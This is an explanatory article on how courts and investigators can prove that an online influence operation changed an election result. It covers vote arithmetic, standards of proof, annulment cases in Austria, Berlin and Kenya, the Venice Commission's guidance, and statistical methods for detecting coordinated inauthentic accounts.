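# Proving that an online influence operation changed an election result

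## What has to be proved

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it or how it works. During election campaigns, these operations often use fake social media accounts whose operators pose as ordinary voters. In *Online Influence Campaigns*, Musulan, Xia and colleagues (2025) list governments, political parties, private contractors, activists and people seeking advertising money among the operators. They also note that the material can be true, and that the deception may lie only in who is speaking or how many speakers there are.

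Losing candidates sometimes allege that an online influence operation decided the result, and almost every country gives a court or other body the power to cancel an election. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election over an online campaign. Within two months, the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, published its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). The Commission found no common, precise standard, in international rules or national practice, for how much proof such a decision needs.

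### An invented election

Suppose that one million people vote in an election with two candidates, Archer and Bell. Archer wins by 505,000 votes to 495,000, a lead of 10,000. A week later journalists report that 400 fake accounts spent the campaign praising Archer and attacking Bell, and that their posts drew 20 million views. Bell asks a court to cancel the result. The complaint contains five separate claims:

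1. The conduct happened: the accounts were fake, and someone ran them together.
2. The conduct broke a rule.
3. A named person, party, company or state was responsible.
4. Voters in this election saw the material.
5. Enough of those voters changed their behaviour to alter the result.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Analysts usually detect a network from its behaviour, such as accounts repeatedly sharing the same posts within seconds of each other. Party volunteers and fans do that too. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is the usual term for accounts acting together while misleading others about who they are or whether they are independent. Coordination is much easier to measure than inauthenticity. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) analysed tweets about the 2019 British general election and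 labelled the accounts only as coordinated, because the data were not enough to determine whether they were authentic.

Proving that the accounts were fake would not show that anyone broke election law. Fake accounts usually violate a platform's terms of service, which are not election law. Bell would need to prove a violation such as undeclared campaign spending or a banned foreign contribution, because the Venice Commission holds that cancelling an election result must in principle be based on a violation of law.

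The content of the posts does not reveal their author either. Attribution means identifying who ran or paid for an operation, with a stated degree of confidence. Archer benefited from the 400 accounts, but a foreign government or an admirer Archer has never met could have run them. The Venice Commission warns judges against treating online support for a candidate as part of that candidate's campaign merely because it succeeded.

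The 20 million views do not establish exposure, which means how many voters saw the material and how often. If the average viewer saw 50 of the posts, 400,000 people account for all the views. If half of those people live abroad, are too young to vote or did not vote, 200,000 voters remain. The operators' own figures deserve particular suspicion. *Disinformation*, a review of the 2024 elections by CREST, a British security research centre, concludes that the performance indicators used by Russian operatives inflate the impact of their work.

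Even an exact count of the voters who saw an operation's posts would not show how many were persuaded. Some people scroll past a post, some dislike it, and many already agreed with it. Those who already agreed can be a large group. On Twitter in 2016, people who called themselves strong Republicans saw roughly nine times as many posts from Russian influence accounts as Democrats and independents did, according to *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*.

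Shares and reposts are better evidence of attention than views are. Di Marco and colleagues reconstructed how 49,331 tweets from the British campaign spread and counted the ordinary accounts that picked up a post directly from a coordinated one. They compared that count with the most accounts that an equal number of spreaders could have reached from the best possible positions, and found that the coordinated accounts had little influence. They also simulated how posts from a separate set of state-backed campaigns would travel through retweet networks. Those results varied widely, and several operations reached as far as, or further than, an equal number of the best-connected accounts would have. But like views, these measures only show how far posts spread, and a campaign could score very high on them without changing any votes.

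The last claim has two parts. *The Romanian 2024 Election Annulment*, by the International Foundation for Electoral Systems (IFES), separates causality (how the interference swayed voters) from scale (whether it swayed enough of them to change the result). Scale is easier to quantify.

### How many votes

Archer won by M votes, and s is the number of people who voted for Archer because of the operation but would otherwise have voted for Bell. Without the operation, Archer would have had s fewer votes and Bell s more, so Archer's lead would have been M − 2s. Bell would therefore have won if s is larger than M/2. With a lead of 10,000, the election would have been tied without the operation if s is exactly 5,000, and Bell would have won by 500,001 to 499,999 if s is 5,001.

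Changes in turnout count for half as much as switched votes. A person who voted for Archer but would otherwise have stayed at home adds one vote to the lead, and so does a Bell supporter whom the operation kept at home. The result changes only if the number of such people, t, is larger than the margin M, which here means at least 10,001. If an operation both switched votes and changed turnout, the condition is 2s + t > M, where s is the number of switchers. For example, 3,000 switchers and 4,001 changes in turnout would be just enough.

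These are net figures. If the fake accounts won 6,000 voters for Archer but annoyed another 1,500 into voting for Bell, the net gain is 4,500 switchers, and Archer would still have won by 1,000 votes without the accounts.

The decisive margin is the smallest change in votes that would have altered who won or who qualified, and it may differ from the headline lead. In a two-round election, the gap that matters may be between second and third place. In a three-candidate race, a voter who switches from the third candidate to the winner adds one vote to the lead over the runner-up, whereas a switch from the runner-up adds two. Where voters elect a parliament by district, the national total may not show that a few seats were very close.

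Courts already use a version of this arithmetic. *When Are Elections Good Enough?* (Vickery, Ennis and colleagues, 2018) describes the simplest approach where officials can count the votes tainted by an irregularity, which is to compare that number with the gap between the top two candidates. The Supreme Court of Canada has pointed out that this "magic number" rule is weak because tainted votes do not all go to the winner. The objection is far stronger for online material. Unlike an ineligible person's ballot, the vote of someone who saw a fake account's post is valid, and it is very likely the same vote they would have cast without seeing the post.

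The share of exposed voters who must have switched is more informative than the fact that 200,000 exposed voters outnumber a lead of 10,000. Erasing that lead takes 5,000 switches, or 2.5 percent of those exposed. But if four in five would have chosen Archer anyway, the operation could have won over only the other 40,000, and one in eight of them must have switched. Whether such rates are believable depends on measured effects, which a later section works through with real figures.

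### The election that did not happen

Each of these calculations depends on a counterfactual, the result that would have occurred with the same voters, candidates and news but without the operation's 400 accounts. Nobody can observe that result, because an electorate votes only once, under one set of conditions. The secret ballot also hides individual choices, and voters who try to explain their own choice may not know what influenced them.

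Researchers can compare people who saw the material with people who did not, but the two groups usually differ to begin with. Suppose that Archer's fake accounts persuaded nobody, and that their posts reached mostly people who already liked Archer. Of the 200,000 exposed voters, 160,000 chose Archer, or 80 percent. Of the other 800,000, 345,000 chose Archer, or about 43 percent. An analyst who compared only those two percentages would wrongly conclude that the posts had a very large effect.

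Advertisers hold back a control group to measure an ad's effect. The Moscow Times' *Yes, Russia Abused Facebook. But Did It Work?* (2018), an opinion piece, describes a Facebook measure called "lift", which estimates how much of an audience would have bought the product anyway. Across 15 commercial campaigns, lift ranged from minus 3.5 percent to 153.2 percent, and the analysts could distinguish it statistically from zero in only eight. The sponsors of those campaigns could see the purchases, but the piece argues that the method cannot work for elections because nobody can track how individuals vote.

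Researchers can study an influence operation's effect on voting by comparing groups and places. *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, 2021) summarises a review of 82 studies that compared exposed with unexposed people. In the work on Ukraine, people appeared more likely to vote for pro-Russian candidates after repeated exposure to Russian television. Comparisons like this yield a persuasion effect, which is the average change in vote choice or turnout caused by exposure. Researchers can use that average to help estimate how many votes changed, but they cannot use it to identify the people who cast them.

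The review contained much less evidence about online operations. Only 21 of the 82 studies dealt with social media, and only one tested whether a foreign government had used it to sway voters in a democratic election. It found no effect on the beliefs of American Twitter users. Most of the studies measured exposure over days or years, and none covered the weeks or months that an election campaign lasts. The review only covers research up to 2020.

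Comparing exposed and unexposed voters can also miss effects. If an exposed voter repeats a fake account's story to a neighbour, or a newspaper picks it up, the supposedly unexposed group has received it too, and the measured difference shrinks. CREST judges direct exposure in the United States to be tiny, and infers that if operations there work at all, they must work through other channels. Those channels are harder to measure, and a court would want evidence of them before assuming they changed many votes.

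### Who must prove it, and how convincingly

The party with the burden of proof must supply the evidence and loses if it falls short. In election cases that party is normally the challenger, because official results are presumed valid. Vickery and colleagues recount that after Liberia's 2017 presidential election, the country's Supreme Court accepted that the challengers had shown some violations but ruled against them because they had not proved that the violations determined the outcome.

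The burden of proof can shift during a case. Kenya's Supreme Court held in 2017 that once petitioners produce enough evidence to call an election into question, the other side, usually the electoral body, must show that it complied with the law or that the irregularities did not affect the result. If a court opens a case on its own initiative, no challenger carries the burden, and the Venice Commission expects the court to explain what evidence convinced it. The ordinary burden is hard to meet for someone in Bell's position, because the platform holds the exposure data and election petitions have short deadlines.

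The standard of proof is how convinced a decision-maker must be before treating a fact as established. Vickery and colleagues find three levels in election cases:

| Standard | What it requires | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not (also "balance of probabilities" or "preponderance of the evidence") | The claim is more probably true than false | Over 50 percent |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The claim is substantially more likely than not | About 75 percent |
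| Beyond reasonable doubt | Evidence that one can act on without hesitation | No agreed figure; short of certainty |

They report no international consensus on which standard of proof to use, but see a strong argument for requiring more than the lowest one before a court overturns an election. Some Nigerian jurists, however, have warned that the criminal standard defeats petitions with real merit.

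The choice of level matters more as the chain of claims gets longer. Suppose a judge considers each of Bell's five claims 80 percent likely, given that the earlier ones hold. The probability that all five are true is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. Courts usually apply the standard to each element separately, so Bell could succeed on every claim at the lowest level even though at least one of them is probably false.

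A standard of proof also has to apply to a particular fact, and legal systems disagree about which one. Suppose an expert estimates a 30 percent chance that the fake accounts caused more than 5,000 voters to switch. Bell has then failed to show that the operation probably changed the result, but may well have shown that it could have. Some countries require proof that it probably did, while others accept proof that it could have (see the next section). The Venice Commission wants a high threshold, with genuine and objective doubt about the result, but considers it too demanding to require proof of an actual effect.

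### Did it happen, did it matter, did it decide

In public argument, people tend to treat three questions as one: whether interference occurred, whether it had any effect, and whether it decided the election. Suppose the 400 accounts switched 1,200 votes. Then interference occurred and had an effect, but Archer would still have won by 7,600 votes without it.

Canada's inquiry into its 2019 and 2021 general elections considered separately whether foreign interference occurred and whether it changed the results. In the Foreign Interference Commission's *The Initial Report in a Nutshell* (2024), Commissioner Marie-Josée Hogue concludes that interference did occur, but that the Liberal Party would have governed without it. Interference may have affected the results in a small number of ridings (constituencies), though she could not say so with certainty. She also found that it reduced public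 confidence in Canadian democracy, an effect that vote counts would not measure, and called this perhaps the greatest harm.

The American intelligence agencies answered only the first question. Their January 2017 assessment, which The Black Vault reproduces as *Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections* (2017), describes Russian activities but does not assess their impact on the outcome. The agencies said that they do not analyse American political processes or public opinion. Readers who took the assessment as a finding that Russia had or had not decided the election were mistaken.

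An "impact" on an election can mean altered vote counts or influence on voters' choices. *Intelligence Community suppression of intelligence*, a 2025 memorandum from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, concerns whether cyberattacks on infrastructure had an impact on the 2016 election. House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Memo on DNI and HPSCI report* replies that the agencies had said all along that they had no evidence of altered vote counts, and that their concern was hacked emails and covert social media activity. An investigator can check for altered counts by examining machines and paper records, but those records cannot show why people voted as they did.

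## The legal tests for cancelling an election

Annulment is a binding decision that an election result is void, and a new vote normally follows. Norway and Mexico both use an outcome test, under which a court may annul an election only if a violation affected the result, or may have affected it. If Archer and Bell had competed in Norway, Bell would have to convince the judges that the fake accounts probably affected the result. In Mexico, a possible effect could be enough.

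### The Venice Commission's two requirements

The main European guideline is the Venice Commission's Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters, which dates from 2002. Under the Code, whoever hears election appeals must have the power to annul a result where irregularities "may have affected the outcome". After the Romanian annulment, the president of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly asked the Venice Commission when a constitutional court can invalidate an election. Its urgent report of January 2025 answers that general question and does not judge the Romanian facts. The Commission sets two requirements:

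1. Clearly established facts prove significant irregularities.
2. Those irregularities distorted the result.

The Commission interprets the requirement of distortion in light of the Code's phrase "may have affected". Read on its own, the requirement would oblige a challenger to prove that the result changed, but the Commission says a court need not firmly establish an actual effect, which will not always be possible. Bell would therefore need firm proof that the fake accounts existed and broke the law, but not that they switched 5,001 votes.

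This leniency is practical, because breaches of the rules on campaign money, transparency and media access are hard to convert into a number of votes. A judge who required proof of an actual effect could almost never order a new election. The Commission argues that these rules, which exist to give candidates equal chances, would lose their effectiveness if judges had no remedy for gross violations, and that in extreme cases the only effective remedy is a new election.

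The Commission still wants annulment to be a last resort. It cites the European Court of Human Rights, which expects challengers to show convincingly that the result could have been different. That court has applied the right to free elections to legislative elections but not presidential ones, though the Commission draws on its reasoning for both. Judges may add up many small irregularities, because their combined effect on the result matters more than the gravity of any one of them. They should annul only if a new election would do less harm than letting a flawed result stand. If an attack from abroad leaves the consequences uncertain, judges may also consider state sovereignty when deciding how much of the election to annul. This gives courts some extra discretion in cases of foreign interference, but the Commission does not say how much.

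### How national tests differ

The table adds England and Kenya to the countries that the Commission compares.

| Country | What a challenger must show |
|---|---|
| Norway, Romania | The irregularities more likely than not affected the result |
| Estonia, South Korea, Serbia | They may have affected the result, and the effect was substantial or significant |
| Mexico | They may have affected the result |
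| Germany | There is a "concrete and not entirely remote possibility" that they affected the allocation of seats |
| Austria | They could have influenced the result |
| Malta | One may reasonably suppose that they affected the result; the constitution names foreign influence as a possible ground |
| England | Corrupt or illegal practices were so extensive that one may reasonably suppose they affected the result |
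| Kenya | Either the violations affected the result, or officials did not run the election according to constitutional principles |

If an expert estimated a 30 percent chance that the fake accounts changed the winner, that would not be enough to cancel the election in Norway. It might be enough in Germany, because a 30 percent chance is not remote.

Malta's express mention of foreign influence concerns whose conduct can count. In a number of countries, the acts of outsiders such as the mass media cannot lead to annulment. The Commission disagrees with that restriction, arguing that outside interference can do at least as much damage as a violation by a candidate. Even in Malta, proving that a foreign state ran the 400 accounts would not be enough. Bell would also have to give the court grounds for supposing that the accounts affected the result.

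In England, section 164 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 voids an election if corrupt or illegal practices, committed to help elect someone, prevailed so extensively that they may reasonably be supposed to have affected the result. Bribery is a corrupt practice, and some breaches of the campaign spending rules are illegal practices, so the rule can cover conduct long before polling day. It does not require a count of bribed or misled voters. A separate rule in the same Act voids a winner's election if the winner or the winner's agents committed a corrupt or illegal practice, whether or not it affected the result.

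### Kenya: how the election was run

Kenya's Supreme Court moved further from the outcome test when it annulled the presidential election of August 2017. The declared result was 54 percent for Uhuru Kenyatta and 44 percent for Raila Odinga (Mutuma, 2021, *Kenya's annulled presidential election*). In a short determination on 1 September, the majority held that the electoral commission had failed to conduct the election as the Constitution requires (*Raila Amolo Odinga v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission*, 2017). Two judges dissented.

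Much of the problem lay in the transmission of results. A passage of the judgment in hbriefs' *Raila Amolo Odinga Ors v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission Ors* records that the electoral commission declared a winner before receiving results from 11,883 polling stations. In a letter of 15 August, the commission admitted that it still lacked authentic result forms from 5,015 stations, representing up to 3.5 million votes.

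The legal argument was about section 83 of Kenya's Elections Act, under which a breach of election law does not void an election if officials followed the constitutional principles "or" if the breach did not affect the result. The Supreme Court of Kenya's full judgment, *Presidential Petition No. 1 of 2017* (2017), traces the section to England's Ballot Act of 1872, where the corresponding word was "and". The electoral commission argued that a breach must have materially affected the process or the result. The petitioners answered that an unconstitutional election would then stand whenever nobody could prove its effect on the result. The majority sided with the petitioners and held that an election could be voided either because officials had not followed the constitutional principles or because a breach had affected the result. It annulled the election without finding that Odinga had won.

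The judges combined this broad ground with a demanding standard of proof. The petitioners wanted the balance of probabilities, but the court kept an intermediate standard, between that and proof beyond reasonable doubt, because a petition affects the votes of the whole electorate and not only the rights of the two sides. For criminal allegations, it requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The judgment is not entirely consistent, since the court ends a paragraph defending the intermediate standard by saying that the allegations must be "more probable to have occurred than not".

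Bell could gain little from the Kenyan approach, because its constitutional principles bind the officials who run an election. The 400 accounts did not stop anyone from voting or corrupt the count. If Bell also accused someone of a crime, such as taking illegal foreign money, the criminal standard of proof would apply to that claim.

### Austria 2016: an annulment without manipulation

In Austria's presidential runoff of 22 May 2016, Alexander Van der Bellen received 2,251,517 votes and Norbert Hofer 2,220,654, a margin of 30,863. Hofer's side challenged the handling of postal ballots. Under Austrian law, only district election boards may open and count these ballots, and the political parties nominate members to these boards so that they can watch one another. The Austrian Constitutional Court (2016) found that officials in 14 districts had broken these rules, for example by opening envelopes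 without the full board present.

The judges then tested whether the breaches could have changed the winner. They used only 11 of the 14 districts, because those already held 77,769 postal ballots, far more than the margin. Their calculation had three steps:

1. They subtracted the valid postal votes in those districts from both totals, which left Van der Bellen with 2,210,206 votes and Hofer with 2,186,175.
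2. They gave all 77,769 ballots to Hofer, including those that officials had ruled invalid.
3. They compared the new totals. Hofer now led by 53,738.

The court stated that no witness had noticed any sign of manipulation. It also accepted that the postal results in these districts looked statistically normal, which made large-scale manipulation unlikely, but it refused to treat probability as the test. Under case law dating back to 1927, a breach of a rule designed to prevent manipulation is grounds for cancelling an election if it involves enough votes to change the result.

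The judges gave two reasons for this strict approach. First, individuals can rarely prove a specific act of fraud, so requiring such proof would leave almost every breach without a remedy. Second, the people best placed to manipulate a count are those who control the state, so the law tries to remove the opportunity in advance. If officials open ballots without supervision, nobody can later reconstruct what they did with them.

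Neuwirth and Schachermayer (2016), in *Some Statistics concerning the Austrian Presidential Election 2016*, estimated how likely it was that the true postal votes had elected Hofer. He would have needed 15,432 more of them (half the margin, rounded up), which would have raised his share of the valid postal vote in the 11 doubtful districts from 45 to 66 percent. They measured how closely Hofer's postal votes followed his polling-station votes in the other 106 districts, and used that relationship to predict his postal votes in the 11. The probability that he had reached the necessary total was about 1.3 in 10 billion. It rose to about 5 in 100 million when they added the three remaining districts to the doubtful group.

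Figures this small depend on the model's assumptions, especially that the 11 districts resembled the others. But even if the first estimate were a million times too low, the probability would be only about 1 in 7,600. The Austrian case is therefore an extreme example of the possibility tests, under which a court can annul an election even though the winner almost certainly won.

The court's second ground was the early release of partial results. From about 1 p.m. on election day, the federal electoral authority gave these results to some 20 media and research organisations, on condition that they publish nothing before 5 p.m. Results spread on social media while people were still voting, and a press agency described Hofer's victory as "pretty certain". The judges did not estimate how many voters had seen these reports or which candidate had gained from them. They held that the leak could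 have influenced the outcome, given the close result and the nationwide spread of the information.

The court limited that reasoning to influence by the state, which makes it less useful than it looks for someone in Bell's position. The Austrian principle of free elections protects voters from influence by public authorities, and the judges said it is not meant to prevent purely private influence, even on large numbers of people. Hofer's side had also complained that private individuals pressured voters by posting photographs of their completed ballots, but the court found no violation.

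Austria repeated the whole runoff in December 2016, and Van der Bellen won again.

### Berlin: repeating part of the vote

German voters elected their federal parliament, the Bundestag, on 26 September 2021. Berlin also held state and district elections, a referendum and a marathon that day. Some polling stations ran out of ballot papers or closed temporarily, and at some, people queued for more than an hour. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Bundestag elections must be repeated in 455 of 2,256 polling districts* (2023) explains why the judges ordered only a partial repeat.

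The judges began with a test they call potential causality, under which an error matters only if there is a specific possibility, not a far-fetched one, that it affected the allocation of seats. They thought it rather likely that long queues and closures had kept some people from voting. The Social Democrats needed only 802 more party votes for an additional seat. In one constituency, the gap between the winner and the runner-up equalled just 26 percent of the number of non-voters.

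Under the same test, the judges disregarded other errors. Officials had given Bundestag ballots to a few people who were not entitled to vote, but no party would have gained or lost a seat even if all of them had voted for the same party.

German judges may also use likely voting behaviour as a rough guide, whereas the Austrian court treated it as unknowable and considered every theoretical form of manipulation. This difference can determine whether an election is cancelled. Under the German test, the chance that Austria's postal votes had really elected Hofer would probably not count as "concrete and not entirely remote".

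The judges limited the repeat under a principle of minimum interference, which allows a court to correct only as much as the error requires. They confirmed errors in 339 of the 2,256 districts, about 15 percent, and added districts that shared a postal count with them. They would have cancelled the entire Berlin vote only if the errors had made the existing allocation of seats intolerable. Berlin's own constitutional court had cancelled the whole state election held on the same day because it presumed that the errors there affected 88 of the 147 seats. Voters in the 455 districts voted again on 11 February 2024, the date announced in the Federal Returning Officer's *2021 Bundestag election will be repeated in parts of Berlin*.

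In Austria, a partial repeat was not possible. Austrians with a postal voting card could use it in any district, and officials then mixed their ballots with the local ones. The Austrian Constitutional Court (2016) gives the example of a voter from Linz who had voted in Salzburg. A repeat in Linz alone would have given that person a second valid vote. Leaked partial results had also reached the whole country.

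### Why these tests fit ballots better than persuasion

All of these calculations start from the number of ballots or voters affected. In Austria it was 77,769 postal ballots, and in Berlin it was the number of people who might have voted if the polling stations had worked properly. The Venice Commission lists other irregularities whose probable effect a court can determine objectively, such as lost ballots, double voting and missing ballot papers for one party. If the number is uncertain, judges can compare the affected polling stations with similar ones nearby, much as Neuwirth and Schachermayer did.

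A campaign violation has no such number. The nearest equivalent is the 200,000 voters who saw the posts praising Archer, 160,000 of whom voted for Archer. If a court treated their votes as the Austrian judges treated the postal ballots, it would subtract them from both candidates' totals and give all 200,000 to Bell, who would then win by 655,000 to 345,000. The calculation is absurd because it assumes that every exposed voter might really have been a Bell supporter, including the many who had backed Archer for years.

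The Austrian method makes more sense for mishandled ballots than for influence operations. When officials handle ballots without supervision, the evidence of how people voted becomes unreliable, and the court is asking what the true count was. After an influence operation, the count is still reliable. Bell disputes how people would have voted in a different campaign, and the Austrian court has been unwilling to speculate about that. It distinguished the 2016 case from a 1988 ruling about a group's exclusion from the ballot, which had led to "purely speculative and hypothetical" arguments about the outcome.

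Online material also makes it difficult to limit a repeat vote to the affected areas. The Code of Good Practice favours repeating the vote only in the constituencies or polling stations where irregularities occurred. A social media post is visible everywhere, and the platform's data may not show which district a viewer votes in. Unless an operation clearly targeted certain areas, a court would have to choose between repeating the whole election and leaving the result in place.

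A new vote would also not restore the electorate to its earlier state. Officials can fix a shortage of ballot papers by printing more, but voters whom an operation has persuaded will still hold the same opinions at the second election, and they will also have heard about the annulment. The Commission accepts that circumstances will always have changed by the time of a repeat election, and says only that the original problem must not recur.

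### What the Commission says about online campaigns

The Commission distinguishes what candidates say from how their campaigns are paid for and disclosed. Political messages are mostly value judgments, which freedom of expression protects unless they are, for example, hate speech. Candidates often regard their opponents' policy statements as disinformation. Given rulings by the European Court of Human Rights, the Commission finds it "hard to see" how the content of candidates' messages could justify annulment.

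This passage concerns candidates' own messages. It does not settle how a court should treat false stories posted by a foreign state's fake accounts, although the Commission accepts elsewhere that foreign interference can be a ground for annulment.

Breaches of finance and transparency rules are a more promising basis. The Commission wants the general rules, including restrictions on anonymous and foreign contributions, to apply online as they do elsewhere. A judge would first decide whether a candidate's campaign, or the support it received from others, broke those rules, and then whether the breach was significant enough that it could have influenced the outcome. Bell would do better to look for an undeclared payment to the people who ran the 400 accounts than to argue that their posts were untrue. The court could establish that violation from records, although the payment would not show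 how many voters the posts persuaded.

The evidence must also be open to challenge. According to the Commission, a decision to annul should state precisely which violations occurred and what proves them, and the candidates it would affect must be able to submit evidence and arguments. The decision must not rest solely on classified intelligence, which judges may use only as context because the parties and the public cannot verify it. This restriction matters a great deal for influence operations, since governments often learn who ran them from sources they do not want to reveal.

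Short deadlines are another obstacle. The Code recommends three to five days for lodging an appeal and the same for a first decision. In Austria in 2016, a challenger had one week to contest a presidential result and the court had four weeks to rule. The Commission accepts longer periods for complicated disputes about campaigning or campaign finance. It also thinks the law should let courts reconsider a confirmed result if evidence of manipulation emerges later, though some countries do not allow annulment once the winner has taken office.

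### How much "may have affected" rules out

Taken literally, the phrase excludes very little. Any campaign that reached a few thousand voters may have affected a close election, and so may a television debate or bad weather. The main limit on annulment is that someone must have acted illegally. If Archer won over 50,000 people with lawful advertising, Bell would have no case. But small violations are common in large campaigns, and if the lead is narrow enough, even a late spending report might conceivably have affected the result.

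A second limit is the number of voters the operation reached. If only 4,000 eligible voters had seen the posts, and nobody had passed the content on, the operation could not have erased Archer's lead of 10,000, because even 4,000 switched votes would have reduced it by only 8,000. The German court used the same reasoning when it disregarded the votes of ineligible people. This test cannot rule out an operation that reached 200,000 voters, but it also cannot rule out many operations that persuaded almost nobody.

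For those larger operations, the ruling depends on how literally a court reads the word "may". Under a pure possibility test, ignorance oddly helps the challenger, because the less anyone knows about an operation's effect, the harder it is to rule out a large one. In the Berlin case, the German judges refused to reason this way about whether errors had occurred. The complainants argued that there must have been many more errors than the records contained, and the court answered that a complaint cannot succeed where nobody can establish whether an error happened.

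The Commission's phrase "genuine and objective doubts" suggests that claims about effects need the same rigour. A doubt is objective if it rests on evidence about this election or about comparable campaigns. A court could reasonably ask Bell for studies in which similar material switched about 2.5 percent of the voters it reached, and for a range of estimates that includes the decisive margin. The Commission asks judges to explain their methodology when they assess campaign violations, but it does not say which methodology would be adequate.

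Some courts also look at the scale of the wrongdoing. The Commission cites a 2022 decision in which Mexico's electoral tribunal upheld a result because the violations were not widespread, repeated or systematic. The only fully proven irregularities involved two public servants who had taken part in campaign events. This test excludes trivial complaints without any estimate of votes, but it cannot identify serious violations that did not change the result. It is also close to Brazil's gravity test, under which conduct is punishable for its seriousness alone.

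Barredo Artiguez (2026), in *Tribunales constitucionales y anulación de elecciones*, argues that legislatures should create a specific procedure for annulling elections that digital irregularities have seriously affected, because such cases may soon no longer be exceptional. Norway has a narrow version of such a procedure. Under a 2022 constitutional amendment, two thirds of its parliament can order a new election if an extraordinary event has prevented a significant portion of the electorate from voting, and the Commission counts cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns among such events. The rule might cover an operation that gave a large part of the electorate the wrong polling date, but it would not cover one that persuaded the same people to vote for Archer, since they could still vote.

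## How investigators identify coordinated accounts and their operators

Bell has to show that the 400 accounts worked together and that a particular person or organisation ran them. Researchers can often find signs of coordination in public posts. Investigators usually need private records from platforms, domain sellers and banks to name an operator.

### How detection works

Most methods look for pairs of accounts that behave suspiciously alike. The usual procedure has five steps:

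1. Collect posts about a topic over a fixed period.
2. Record what each account did, such as which links it shared, which posts it reposted and when.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Draw a network in which lines connect similar accounts, and delete the weak lines.
5. Read the profiles and posts of the accounts in the remaining clusters.

Measures of coordination have to allow for popularity, because two accounts sharing the day's biggest news story is very little evidence that they are coordinated. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) gives each item a weight of ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 1,000 accounts, a link shared by 500 has a weight of 1.1, and a link shared by only five has a weight of 5.3.

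Each account then has a list of weighted items, and the similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists. It ranges from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same items in the same proportions). Suppose two accounts each shared one of these popular links and one of these rare ones. Their similarity is 0.04 if they have only the popular link in common and 0.96 if they have only the rare one in common.

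### The 2024 American campaign

Cinus, Luceri and Minici applied this approach to the American presidential election in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024). They searched for election keywords in May and June 2024 and collected 6 million posts from 178,379 accounts on X, 4.3 million messages from 15,537 Telegram channels, and 46,310 posts from 6,137 Facebook pages and groups.

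To find accounts that promoted the same websites, the investigators kept only accounts that had shared at least ten different links, and ignored very rare and very common links. They then deleted weak ties between accounts, along with poorly connected accounts. There is no rule for how much to delete, so they tried many combinations and looked for a jump in density, the share of possible ties within a cluster that actually exist. On Telegram, they kept the top 1 percent of ties and the top 1 percent of accounts, because the density of the least dense cluster then jumped from 0.18 to 0.87. On Facebook, they kept half of the ties and 55 percent of the accounts.

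In a separate search for similar wording, the researchers connected accounts whose posts on the same day had an average similarity of at least 0.95, and kept the best-connected 0.5 percent. AI-written text weakens this method because AI makes it easy to rephrase every post.

Together the searches flagged 764 accounts on X, 233 on Telegram and 25 on Facebook. The coordinated Telegram channels posted more than 2,000 links to Russian state-affiliated outlets, nearly half of all such links in the data. Yet none of the channels belonged to a media organisation. Cinus and colleagues treat this as a sign of possible Russian interference. But someone who liked the outlets could have shared the same links, and the data do not show who ran the channels.

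The Facebook results show why the fifth step matters. The researchers read the 16 accounts that their wording search had flagged and found that all of them were associated with The Young Turks, a left-leaning American news network. A media company that posts the same story on all its pages is coordinating them, but not pretending they are independent. The paper still includes these accounts in its total for coordinated inauthentic activity.

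### When genuine supporters look coordinated

Supporters of the same candidate follow the same news, react to the same debates and are often awake at the same hours, so their accounts can look coordinated, especially the most active ones. Silva and colleagues estimated how similar two accounts would be by chance, given how often they posted and how popular each item was. In data from a Cuban operation, the typical chance similarity of two equally active accounts rose from about 0.2 at ten hashtag uses to above 0.9 at 500.

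Two real pairs in that dataset had similarity scores of about 0.74, so a fixed cut-off of 0.7 would have flagged both. For the less active pair, chance would produce such a score less than 1 percent of the time, but the busier pair was less alike than most random pairs with the same level of activity.

Investigators must choose how to define the behaviour they would expect by chance. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, compared four definitions on 26 known operations. One allows for each account's usual hours. Another allows for how quickly each item spread, so that people who react to a viral post at the same time are not mistaken for coordinated accounts. For most kinds of behaviour, the choice of definition changed whether the operations should be easy, hard or impossible to detect.

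They also found that their search methods returned unusually dense clusters even when the methods missed the operation. This is a problem for Cinus and colleagues, who used density to choose their thresholds and left tests of statistical significance to future work. Adding ordinary accounts for comparison can overturn a finding. Iannucci and colleagues cite Pantè and others (2025), who did this and found no statistical evidence of the coordination between states that earlier studies had suggested.

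Small operations are harder to detect. Iannucci and colleagues define the signal as how much more synchronised coordinated pairs of accounts are than independent pairs. If k accounts coordinate among n, the minimum signal for detecting a group as small as Bell's is about √(2 ln(n/k)/(k − 1)). Below that level, the probabilities of a false alarm and of a miss add up to at least 0.34 under any method. Among 100,000 accounts, the minimum is about 0.17 if 400 coordinate and about 0.63 if 40 do. Analysts can lower the minimum by combining different kinds of behaviour. Four independent kinds with equally strong signals would halve it.

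### False alarms and misses

Suppose Archer's 400 fake accounts are among 100,000 that discuss the election. A loose threshold flags 320 of them, but it also flags 996 of the 99,600 genuine accounts (1 percent), so about three quarters of the flagged accounts are genuine. A strict threshold flags only 40 of the fake accounts, but just 10 genuine ones.

Cinus and colleagues chose a strict detection method. When they tested it on 26 known operations, more than 90 percent of the accounts it flagged belonged to an operation, but it found only about 10 percent of the operations' accounts. That strictness is sensible when a researcher is about to accuse people of deception, but it makes the method a poor basis for estimating exposure, because most of the network would be missing from the count.

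The 90 percent figure might also be lower in a real campaign. In the nine datasets that Silva and colleagues took from the same collection, roughly one account in 15 belonged to an operation, compared with one in 250 in the invented example. If fake accounts are rarer and the method wrongly flags the same share of genuine ones, more of the flagged group will be genuine.

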